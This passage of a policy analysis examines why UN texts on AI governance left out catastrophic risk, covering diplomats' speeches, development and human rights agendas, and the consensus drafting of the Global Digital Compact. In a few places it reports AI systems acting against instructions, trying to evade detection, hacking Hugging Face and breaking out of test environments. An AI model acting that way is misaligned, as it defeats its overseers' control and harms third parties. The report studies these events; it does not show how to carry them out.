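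| Barbados | Not raised | Not raised | Yes, unless every state can shape the rules | Jahangir and Hendrix |
| India | Not raised | Not raised | Implied, if rules override national choices | Jahangir and Hendrix |
| Argentina | Not raised | Suspicion of governments, not companies | Yes, for any regulation in advance | Jahangir and Hendrix |
| Liberia | No | Not raised | Not raised | ABC News |

The table covers single speeches, so a government may well hold a complaint that it did not raise in September 2026. Diplomats also have reasons to prefer talking about fairness. A minister who tells the Council that the danger is imaginary has to argue with Yoshua Bengio about computer science. Asking for a role in decisions requires no technical expertise and will offend nobody who wants investment from American companies.

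### How far self-interest discredits the companies' warnings

The complaint of self-interest should be tested separately because it would damage the advocates most. It starts with the cost of regulation. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for safety evaluations, lawyers and licence applications that a small rival or a university laboratory in Nairobi could not afford. A leading company may therefore gain from regulation even though it must comply too. Warning that AI systems are very dangerous also suggests that they are very powerful, which helps a company sell them.

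The executives anticipated some of this. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters. Xinhua reported that he also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them, a standard that would bind OpenAI before almost anyone else. He and Amodei both asked the world to make sure no single company or country ends up with concentrated power over AI. At the Council's first meeting on AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic had already warned against handing the future to "a narrow set of private-sector actors", in the words of the United Nations summary.

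The executives' motives remain unclear, because an executive takes little risk in asking for international controls when his own government opposes them and can veto them. At the 2026 meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected new structures of global governance within hours of the executives' appeal.

Witnesses with different interests are more useful. Bengio does not run a company that sells frontier models, and he told the Council that systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Clément Delangue, who also briefed it, leads Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026. His business depends on the free exchange of models, so he stands to lose from tight controls on them. Whether or not anyone is sincere, the break-in shows that a developer can lose control of its agents, though not that such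 a failure could kill on a mass scale.

A suspicious government thus has good reason to reject rules that the companies draft for themselves, but much less reason to conclude that there is no danger. Few governments drew that conclusion in public. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that it could not ignore the executives "because they are right", though Britain also has a large stake in the industry.

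### Which remedies the gatekeeping argument affects

The advocates asked for several measures, and unfairness is a reason to reject only the ones that are unfair. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would apply equally to every country. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits such weapons for all its members on the same terms, and most developing countries belong to it. A state without a frontier laboratory would give up nothing by agreeing to the ban, or to a sentence in a resolution that recognises loss of control as a danger.

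Licensing, which Bengio requested according to Stanciuc, raises a different question, which is who would issue the licences. If each government licenses its own companies, the United States and China decide what the rest of the world must accept. If an international body does it, latecomers must apply for permission to do what the leaders did freely, and experts from the leading countries would probably write the technical criteria. This worry has a precedent in the nuclear agency's statute, which reserves seats on its governing board for the members most advanced in the technology.

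Verification is fairer than it first appears, because Amodei's systems for checking what frontier models can do would put his own company under examination and give other states information they lack. Developing countries would benefit, provided the inspectors reported to all governments and not only to those with the expertise to take part.

Pacing is the hardest case, and Pakistan's position on it was more favourable to the advocates than the word "gatekeeping" suggests. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, Dar said that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI. He also told the Council that humans must stay in control of "limiting the speed and nature of their future capabilities", wording that many advocates would endorse. It goes well beyond the human oversight that states accepted in the Global Digital Compact.

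Pakistan supported limits on other occasions. In a speech largely about military AI, Asif called for a prohibition on AI applications that lack meaningful human control. In November 2026 Pakistan's envoy asked the Council for guardrails to curb an AI arms race and insisted that humans alone must control decisions on nuclear weapons, as Geo News reported in *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Military AI falls outside the mandates of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so these demands did not lead directly to anything on civilian frontier models, but they show that Pakistan's government was comfortable with binding restrictions.

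Türkiye asked for more than most of the advocates did. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called a common legal framework for AI long overdue and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. Türkiye belongs to NATO and not to the G77, so his speech is limited evidence of what developing countries wanted. But Mozambique's deputy foreign minister had made a similar request at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023.

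Much of the resistance was therefore about who decides. Dar wanted open and representative UN forums with universal participation, and Mottley's position implies that she did too. On this point they were closer to the advocates, who had brought their case to the UN, than to the United States, which did not want global governance of AI at all. Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who chaired that September's Assembly debate, asked who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks, and who is accountable for harm. His last two questions imply that he thought AI could do serious damage.

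The advocates could have answered this objection more fully. Guterres said that developing countries should have an equal voice on AI, as they should on climate change, but his most practical request that September went to the countries with the most advanced systems. There is a reason to start with those countries, since only they have frontier AI development to slow. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States and China also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that week. By Dar's reasoning, two governments were making the decisions, even if the deal made everyone a little safer.

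Dar himself was not fully committed to universal forums. He praised Pakistan's role as a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China initiated. A government can sincerely want every state to have a say and still join a smaller group in the meantime, but the advocates could say the same about their summits and coalitions.

Including more countries in negotiations would not satisfy all of them. Barbados objected to rules that it had not helped to write, which wider negotiations could fix. India's claim concerns sovereignty. If each nation has a right to build and deploy models according to its own goals, then a global limit infringes that right even if India helped to draft it. Jaishankar's remarks were brief and he did not reject international rules, so it would be wrong to count India as an opponent. Barbados still seems more likely to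 ratify a treaty on frontier AI.

### Whether the Global South has one position

The speeches of September 2026 make it difficult to speak of a single "Global South" view on AI, as commentators often do. The term is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Mottley wanted rules that every state had shaped, while Milei wanted governments to commit to not regulating in advance. Of two West African countries, Nigeria and Liberia, one warned of paranoia and the other of catastrophe. India wanted room for national models, and Pakistan wanted universal forums.

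Differences in wealth and ambition explain some of this. The G77 includes the United Arab Emirates, which develops its own large models, and countries where many people have no reliable electricity. A cap on frontier models could frustrate an ambitious Gulf state's plans. For many years it would not constrain a government that has no data centres, though that government might still worry about how it would affect the price and quality of the AI it imports.

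The developing countries did share a dislike of being left out. Leaders with little else in common, including the prime ministers of Bangladesh and DR Congo, spoke of a digital divide that could become an AI divide. As a Belgian colony, Congo supplied much of the uranium for the first atomic bombs, from its Shinkolobwe mine, but had no voice in how the world later governed nuclear technology. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, reminded the Assembly that AI infrastructure depends on critical minerals such as cobalt, which Congo exports.

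A shared dislike of exclusion can also explain why the advocates obtained a scientific body before they obtained any recognition of the danger. The Scientific Panel gives developing countries access to expertise that was concentrated in a few companies, and one of its two chairs is a Filipino journalist. Of the institutions the advocates requested, only the panel gave these countries a larger share in decisions about AI. Many developing countries must have been among the 117 states that voted to appoint its members, although Paraguay, a member of the G77, voted against.

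This view less easily explains why UN texts omit loss of control. A suspicious delegation could plausibly refuse even a harmless sentence on the subject, because others could cite it later to justify licences or export restrictions. But most of the statements about gatekeeping date from September 2026, after the Assembly had adopted its main texts on civilian AI in 2024 and 2025. The United States led the drafting of the first of those texts, which also doesn't mention loss of control.

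## The view that development and human rights had the stronger claim

On this view, catastrophic risk lost out to development and human rights, which had more votes, older law and better-organised defenders. Most UN members are developing countries whose governments want AI to improve clinics, schools and farms. AI systems also do harm already, through surveillance, biased decisions and faked images. A diplomat could therefore fully trust the advocates' motives and still give catastrophic risk low priority.

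In July 2026 Uruguay's delegation told the first Global Dialogue, on behalf of the G77 and China, that AI was "first and foremost, a development issue". The statement (Group of 77, 2026) supports human oversight and safe systems but does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. The bloc wanted to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology. It read the Scientific Panel's preliminary report as confirming its concerns, above all that computing power, data and expertise are concentrated in few hands. The bloc did not mention the report's warning about inadequate safeguards.

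The UN's mandate supports this view less clearly than its membership does. The Charter lists peace and security first among the UN's purposes, and preventing mass deaths would fit that purpose well. But the General Assembly kept military AI out of its main texts on AI governance and dealt with capacity-building under an agenda item on economic and social matters. These choices made it natural to discuss AI in terms of development.

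### Resolution 78/311 on capacity-building

China introduced resolution 78/311 with more than 140 sponsors, nearly three-quarters of the UN's members. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024. The United States supported it, and China had co-sponsored the American resolution on safe AI three months earlier, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said his government had acted because the gap in AI technology between North and South was widening.

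In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states resolve to narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build and use AI and those that cannot. They ask:

- developed countries, and developing countries that can afford it, to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms";
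- all states to include AI in their national development plans where appropriate;
- the international community to increase financing and technical assistance;
- UN agencies to give tailored help within their existing mandates and resources;
- the Secretary-General to report on the particular challenges that developing countries face.

None of this requires a government to spend money. "Mutually agreed terms" means the owner of a technology may refuse to share it. The only task with a named recipient and a deadline is the report, which UN staff had to write without extra money.

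China also had its own interests in the text. One paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day the text was adopted without a vote, Fu criticised a proposed US rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips, and said such measures did not create that kind of environment.

The resolution's only statement about danger is that the improper or malicious design and use of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". Its five pages cover the languages in training data, joint research laboratories and the decommissioning of old systems, so there was room for a clause on loss of control. Such a clause would not have diverted money from development projects such as a computing centre in Lusaka. The majority's priorities can explain why development came first, but the complete absence of catastrophic risk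 needs some further explanation, such as the difficulty of negotiating a contested phrase.

### The demand for a fund

The development agenda had less success with funding. In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", so that countries in every region could at least adapt AI models to local needs. States did not create the fund in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month. They instead asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

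In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres delivered *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, a report that sorts countries into five tiers. The lowest tier consists of "AI nascent" states, which have unstable electricity and very little usable data, and the highest consists of the few countries that develop the most advanced models. In the two lowest tiers, returns on investment are often too low to attract enough private capital, so taxes, philanthropy or aid would have to pay for the first computing capacity. Many governments also lacked a plan for using the money. In 2024, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

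At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). UN India reports that he described the target as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue and "a small price for AI diffusion that benefits all".

Five months later the fund still did not exist. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) refers to it as "the proposed Global Fund on AI". The centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for measurable, financed results instead of declarations of intent. The Group of 77 also asked governments to implement the voluntary financing options.

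Advocates of the cause with the most support in the Assembly had therefore won the texts they wanted but not their main institution, the fund. Frontier risk advocates had done better on institutions. The Advisory Body recommended the Scientific Panel and the fund in the same report, and the Assembly created the Panel within a year. A panel of 40 part-time experts is cheap, whereas a fund needs billions of dollars. Cost seems to have mattered more than the number of supporters in governments' decisions about which institutions to create.

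### The human rights organisations' case

When the UN took up AI, human rights organisations could ask most governments to apply treaties they had already joined, while frontier risk advocates had to ask for new commitments. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life and privacy and forbids discrimination. Every UN member except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

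After the first Dialogue, five coalitions of civil society organisations made this case in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted governments to prohibit or suspend biometric mass surveillance, which identifies people in public by their faces or other bodily features. They also opposed social scoring that leads to harmful treatment.

The coalitions pointed to discriminatory tools that diagnose some patients less accurately or skew court decisions. They argued that accountability after the fact is not enough, so companies and states should assess a system's effects on human rights before using it. Victims of such harms can testify about them. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to an image of the thief.

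The coalitions described non-consensual sexual deepfakes and gendered disinformation as "safety failures in their own right". Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the Dialogue that 99 per cent of deepfakes are reportedly sexually suggestive and 96 per cent target women and girls, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The coalitions also asked for a working group on authentic content and cited the Scientific Panel's warning that AI can erode a shared sense of reality.

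For children, they wanted protection from manipulative design and close attention to AI in schools. In his opening speech, Guterres also said that any future agreement had to put safety first, especially the safety of children, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delegates in Geneva could therefore take "safety" to mean protecting teenagers who use chatbots as easily as preventing a system from resisting its operators.

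Many of the people making this case knew UN procedure well. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) began as a group following the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process dating from 2003, and extended its work to the new AI bodies in early 2026. Two other coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, have 45 and 26 member organisations respectively, according to CADE. At a preparatory meeting in March 2026, Paloma Lara Castro of the Latin American group Derechos Digitales cited the exact paragraph of the Global Digital Compact that bases AI cooperation on human rights law (Derechos Digitales, *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

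The campaigners had official allies too. During the Dialogue, the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, warned that AI threatens democracy, free expression and privacy, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The UN also has a permanent human rights office with its own staff, but it had no comparable body for the dangers of frontier AI before the Scientific Panel.

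Present harms may also be easier to campaign on. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

Even so, the human rights organisations did not get the prohibitions they wanted. The co-chairs' areas of emerging agreement include the protection of human rights, and of children in particular, but no ban on any use of AI.

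### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

Some critics, mainly scholars and editors, argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harms that AI does now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in order to answer. A paper on the Global Digital Compact, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, makes a related criticism. It accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but objects to wealthy groups in the North treating it as the most important risk while people elsewhere already suffer from harms such as misinformation in Kenya.

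Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real news items in one style so that only the content differed.

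Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had diverted attention from those harms.

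One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

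This is good evidence about public worry in two rich countries, but much weaker evidence about the UN. A survey respondent can give a high score to both surveillance and extinction. A small country's mission, however, may have one diplomat who covers AI along with debt and climate finance. If she spends an afternoon on a paragraph about loss of control, she cannot spend it on technology transfer, even if she cares about both as much as before. Diversion could therefore occur in negotiations without showing up in a survey. The participants also read only a handful of headlines, while diplomats have heard these warnings for years.

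A study of how diplomats divided their attention would have to count hours, paragraphs or funds, but the programme of the first Dialogue gives a rough indication. Its four clusters were AI's opportunities and wider effects, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Development and human rights each had their own cluster, while frontier risk shared the one on safe AI with the task of making different countries' approaches compatible. The programme shows no sign that the risk of extinction had pushed the other subjects aside.

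### What rights lawyers saw at the first Dialogue

In Geneva, development was the stronger competitor to human rights. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, writing for EJIL: Talk!, examined the statements that governments submitted. The statement from the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Statements from Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI to be grounded in international human rights law.

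Uruguay appears on both sides because its delegation also delivered the G77's statement. A country may support human rights language in its own name but omit it when speaking for the group. The G77's omission is not proof of hostility to human rights, which appear several times in resolution 78/311.

The three lawyers concluded that a global approach based on human rights divides governments. They found that universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the only recurring theme that suited the UN's mandate and might produce commitments. They also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. In the Global Network Initiative report, the five coalitions urged states to treat AI governance as a fundamental human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one".

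Development and human rights were therefore separate causes, and only development clearly had majority support. Human rights advocates had the help of treaties, experienced campaigners and identifiable victims, which got human rights into general wording but not into the largest bloc's statement. Frontier risk advocates had fewer of these advantages, so their worse results are less surprising.

### Volker Türk's letter and the overlap between the agendas

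Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, did more than any other official to link human rights with catastrophic risk. In November 2025 his warnings about generative AI still concerned privacy, political participation, free expression and work, according to SpaceDaily. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he also called on countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines.

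A week later, on 14 September, Türk sent an open letter to states and frontier AI companies. The world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", he wrote, in a passage that appears in the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). He considered voluntary self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He wanted the countries where these companies are based to:

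- require companies to report serious incidents;
- verify what AI systems can do;
- make human rights due diligence compulsory, so that companies must look for risks to people and address them.

The first two correspond to requests that frontier risk advocates made to the Security Council nine days later. Due diligence comes from human rights practice, but it could also cover catastrophic harm, since an engineered pandemic would violate the right to life on an enormous scale. Türk listed life among the rights under threat, along with food, privacy, health and security.

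He also welcomed Amodei's proposal to pace frontier development, but insisted that governments regulate too. He asked China and the United States to align their approaches so that competition would not lower standards. His view that no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept" would have pleased many of the developing countries that feared exclusion.

Türk used "existential" loosely, however. He wrote of "existential risks to every aspect of our lives", which is much broader than a danger of mass death, so a privacy campaigner and a scientist worried about extinction can both accept the phrase.

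The letter is not binding, and it came too late to influence the Assembly's main texts on civilian AI or the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue. Events may also have influenced him more than the advocates' lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

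Some civil society groups had moved towards the advocates' position before Türk did. The Global Network Initiative report lists AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with mass surveillance, among the systems to prohibit or suspend. The Global South Alliance asked for agreed definitions of red lines, according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*. These requests cover misuse better than loss of control. The coalitions' list, which they described as illustrative, has no entry for an AI system that escapes its makers' control.

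The disagreement over open models is harder to resolve. The South Centre wants to promote open-source AI because countries can adapt it to their own languages and needs without depending on one foreign supplier. The five coalitions see similar benefits, provided the public interest governs how people share the models. Both positions conflict with the frontier risk advocates' worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. In resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly noted the benefits and potential risks of open models and encouraged each state to consider them for itself.

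## The view that consensus drafting removed contested language

Another explanation for the absence of catastrophic risk from the Assembly's AI texts is that diplomats draft them by consensus. If any government can hold up a resolution, only sentences that no government strongly opposes will survive, and many governments could find a reason to object to one about AI causing mass deaths. The advocates might therefore have lost despite considerable quiet support.

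Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for the G77, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Scientific Panel, so they adopted "a vague resolution out of political expediency". He was writing about the Panel's working rules, not catastrophic risk, but the same pressure to accept vague wording applies to any disputed sentence.

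### How diplomats make a UN text

The president of the General Assembly first appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, who chair the talks and write the drafts. Sweden and Zambia did this for the Global Digital Compact. The president chose Costa Rica and Spain for resolution 79/325 in November 2024, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators* (2025).

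The co-facilitators collect opinions and then write a "zero draft", a complete text that no state has yet agreed to. Delegations go through it paragraph by paragraph in meetings called readings, and they send in written edits. Companies and nonprofit organisations may also comment, but they cannot block anything. Large groups such as the G77 usually settle a common position first, so a member's proposal has to be accepted by its own group before other states see it.

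After the readings, the co-facilitators issue a revision. In a letter to all delegations, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, explained that they had used the edits that states proposed and added "bridging proposals" where states disagreed. A bridging proposal is often a vaguer phrase that each side can read in its own way. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists five readings of the zero draft of Resolution 79/325 and three of the first revision. The text then went through several more revisions.

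When a text seems close to agreement, the co-facilitators put it under a silence procedure. They send it to every delegation with a deadline, and it counts as agreed if nobody objects in time. An objection "breaks the silence" and reopens the talks. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) explains that the Assembly began using this method during the COVID-19 pandemic and that delegations had 72 hours to object to the Compact's third revision. For the fourth revision of resolution 79/325, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote on 17 July and set the deadline at 1 p.m. the next day. Delegations can object within a day, but they can hardly win support for new wording in that time.

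The Assembly then adopts the text in a formal meeting, where any state can still ask for a vote or propose an amendment. Russia proposed an amendment in September 2024, just before the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is annexed. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) describes this as a last-minute attempt to derail the Pact. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote.

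A government that dislikes one paragraph can also let the text pass unchanged and put on record that it dissociates itself from that paragraph. Argentina dissociated itself from the entire Pact. A state that objected to a sentence on loss of control therefore had a milder option than insisting on its removal.

### A simple model with invented numbers

Political scientists often represent positions in such negotiations as points on a line. Here, 0 is the status quo, with no text on AI risk, and higher numbers are stronger texts. Each bloc of states has an ideal strength, x, and prefers texts closer to it. The bloc therefore accepts any text between 0 and 2x, since those texts are no further from x than the status quo is. The numbers below are invented.

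| Bloc | Ideal strength | Strongest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 12 |
| E | 8 | 16 |

Under consensus, the text can be no stronger than 2, although four of the five blocs would accept 6. Under majority rule, bloc E can propose its ideal of 8 and win, because C, D and E all prefer 8 to no text. This assumes a single yes-or-no vote. If the others can offer amendments, the result moves towards the middle bloc's ideal of 5. If bloc A leaves the talks, the consensus limit rises from 2 to 6, the most that B will accept.

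In the model, campaigners could persuade D and E to want a text twice as strong without changing the result under consensus. Only a change in bloc A would affect it. E also has little bargaining power, because it prefers a weak text to none and so cannot credibly threaten to block one.

The model's main omission is package deals across issues. A text of strength 4 lies 3 units from A's ideal, compared with 1 unit for no text, so accepting it leaves A 2 units worse off. If the other blocs offer A something worth more than that on another subject, such as technology transfer, A will agree. The Compact covered everything from rural internet access to data protection, so the blocs had plenty to trade. The model also leaves out the embarrassment of objecting alone, and it treats wording as having a fixed strength, although "human oversight" might be a 1 to one delegation and a 5 to another.

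### How the Compact's AI passages changed

Successive drafts of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) became weaker on AI safety, though not at every step. Under the zero draft, a scientific panel would issue a report every six months and provide early warnings when necessary. A yearly dialogue would include experts from AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and promote safety standards developed through the AI safety summits. The proposals for six-monthly reports and early warnings came from the UN's Advisory Body on AI, which had presented them to member states a week earlier, according to Lynch (2024) in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*.

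The first revision, in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dropped the references to early warning and six-monthly reports. But it gave the panel the new task of contributing to measures to mitigate risks, and it replaced the dialogue with a contact group of officials responsible for AI safety and governance. Six weeks later, the second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) removed both additions. It also introduced "robust human oversight", which stayed in the final text.

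The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the third revision of the Global Digital Compact, dropped states' commitment to support compatible "safety standards as well as risk management". Instead, states would share best practices and promote common understanding. The revision kept a separate appeal to standards organisations to uphold safety.

| Draft of the Compact | What the panel would do | What states would do about safety | Source |
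|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | Assess risks, report every six months, give early warning | Promote AI safety standards and discuss them with safety institutes | United Nations |
| First revision, 15 May 2024 | Assess risks, contribute to mitigation measures | Support safety standards and risk management, form a contact group | Digital Watch |
| Second revision, 26 June 2024 | Assess impacts and risks, report yearly | Support safety standards and risk management, promote human oversight | United Nations |
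| Third revision, 11 July 2024 | Assess impacts, risks and opportunities | Share best practices, promote human oversight | United Nations |
| Adopted text, 22 September 2024 | Assess impacts, risks and opportunities | Share best practices, promote human oversight | Just Security |

The drafts do not name the governments behind each change. In May 2024 the co-facilitators wrote only that the first revision drew on oral and written inputs from states and observers, according to IISD.

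In a confidential paper sent to other governments in April 2024 and obtained by Lynch, the United States called proposals for new panels and funds premature and warned that a panel might find it difficult to reach "consensus" on technical questions. Two months later, the second revision replaced the aim of "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding", a change that Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) lists among the notable removals. This is some circumstantial evidence that the United States requested the edit, but other governments could have requested it too.

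China wanted talks driven by member states and based on consensus. The zero draft had filled the dialogue with outside experts, but the second revision described it as a meeting of member states. The timing of this change is also consistent with Chinese influence, but that influence can't be shown.

One strong phrase survived the drafting. The zero draft's section on AI began by recognising that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity", some of them still unknown. The first revision moved the phrase to the introduction, where it remains in the United Nations' adopted *Global Digital Compact*. The phrase covers emerging technologies in general, so a delegate citing it about AI would have to argue that AI is one of them, which is not hard to argue.

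None of the AI sections, from the zero draft to the third revision, mentions catastrophe, extinction or loss of control, so the drafts contained no such language for negotiators to delete. This is a serious problem for the view that consensus removed the advocates' language. Co-facilitators may well have written only what they expected to pass, in which case the need for consensus shaped the text before anyone saw it, but that is much harder to prove than a deletion. Negotiators demonstrably removed safety language on early warning, mitigation measures, safety standards and risk management.

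The drafters treated other causes in much the same way. The Advisory Body had asked for a global AI fund with $10 billion to start. The zero draft reduced this to $100 million, the second revision gave no amount, and the third only invited the Secretary-General to suggest ways of raising money. A request for a new UN advisory service on digital human rights became an acknowledgement of the human rights office's existing work. The third revision still included the statement that digital infrastructure "produces significant carbon emissions as well as e-waste". The final text omits it, although nobody seriously disputes the fact. Better evidence on frontier AI would therefore not necessarily have kept a sentence about it in the text.

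The European Union, the G77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were among those that broke the silence procedure on the third revision, according to *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). But the main AI commitments hardly changed between July and September, so those objections probably concerned other parts of the Compact. Most of the safety wording was gone before the silence deadline, which gave each state its clearest chance to block the text.

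### How the Scientific Panel lost early warning and capabilities

Early warning reappeared in February 2025 in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations held by the co-facilitators of the next negotiation. The Scientific Panel would do horizon scanning, "offer early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies", and assess AI systems' capabilities, opportunities, impacts and risks. The G77 (2025) called the paper "a good foundation", but such general praise does not show what the group thought of early warnings.

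The zero draft followed three weeks later. Its paragraph on the Panel's task, which ICC (2025) reproduces, still included AI's capabilities but not early warnings. By the second revision, dated 4 June, capabilities had also been removed, and the Panel was to work by "synthesizing and analyzing existing research" (United Nations, 2025). That wording directs the Panel to studies by others and does not task it with testing frontier models itself.

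The loss of "capabilities" shows how much earlier texts matter. The elements paper wrongly stated that the Assembly had already ordered "impact, risk, opportunity and capability assessments", but the Compact lists only impacts, risks and opportunities. Anyone who wanted to remove capabilities could therefore say that they were merely restoring what leaders had agreed. The Panel may still describe capabilities when it discusses risks, but it has no explicit instruction to do so.

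The second revision also made the Panel's summary report "non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). No government is on record as asking for the word. A likely reason is a dispute that Oweke describes. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the Panel and more say in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence.

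The first revision proposed a "Plenary on AI", where states would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give input, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The adopted resolution has no such body. Unlike the climate panel's summaries for policymakers, the AI Panel's reports do not need government approval. If states cannot edit a report, they have good reason to limit in advance what it may recommend. They may thus have accepted the Panel's independence partly because its reports would be "non-prescriptive".

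This was a mixed result for the advocates. The Panel cannot call for licences or red lines, but its members can describe a danger plainly without 193 governments negotiating the wording. The Plenary might have given states a regular place to respond to the Panel's findings, but it might equally have become another place to dilute them.

The G77 also obtained changes late in the talks. In June 2025 it could not support the second revision and wanted more help for developing countries, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The third revision added open-source software, open data and open AI models to the Dialogue's topics and called on UN agencies to contribute to capacity-building, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports. This looks like the kind of deal the model leaves out. The published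 accounts name no government that withheld its agreement because a draft contained too little on catastrophic risk.

The co-facilitators also weakened a plan for further negotiations. The third revision asked for new co-facilitators to prepare a separate resolution on AI governance before the Compact's review in 2027. The fourth revision, which CADE describes in *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), left this work to the co-facilitators of the review. That draft evidently failed its one-day silence procedure too, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August. The adopted resolution asks only for "common understandings". A promised negotiation on AI governance would have given the advocates a date to prepare for and a text to try to influence.

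### The exclusion of military AI

The Compact's limit to civilian technology also expanded during drafting. The zero draft mentioned "non-military AI safety" once, in a line about standards, and the first revision dropped the phrase. In the second revision, the limit applied to one passage on safe AI systems. In the third, it moved to the introduction and covered the entire Compact. The limit carried over into Resolution 79/325. Digital Watch says it was added in the third revision of that resolution's draft, but Global Partners Digital found it in the opening lines of the second.

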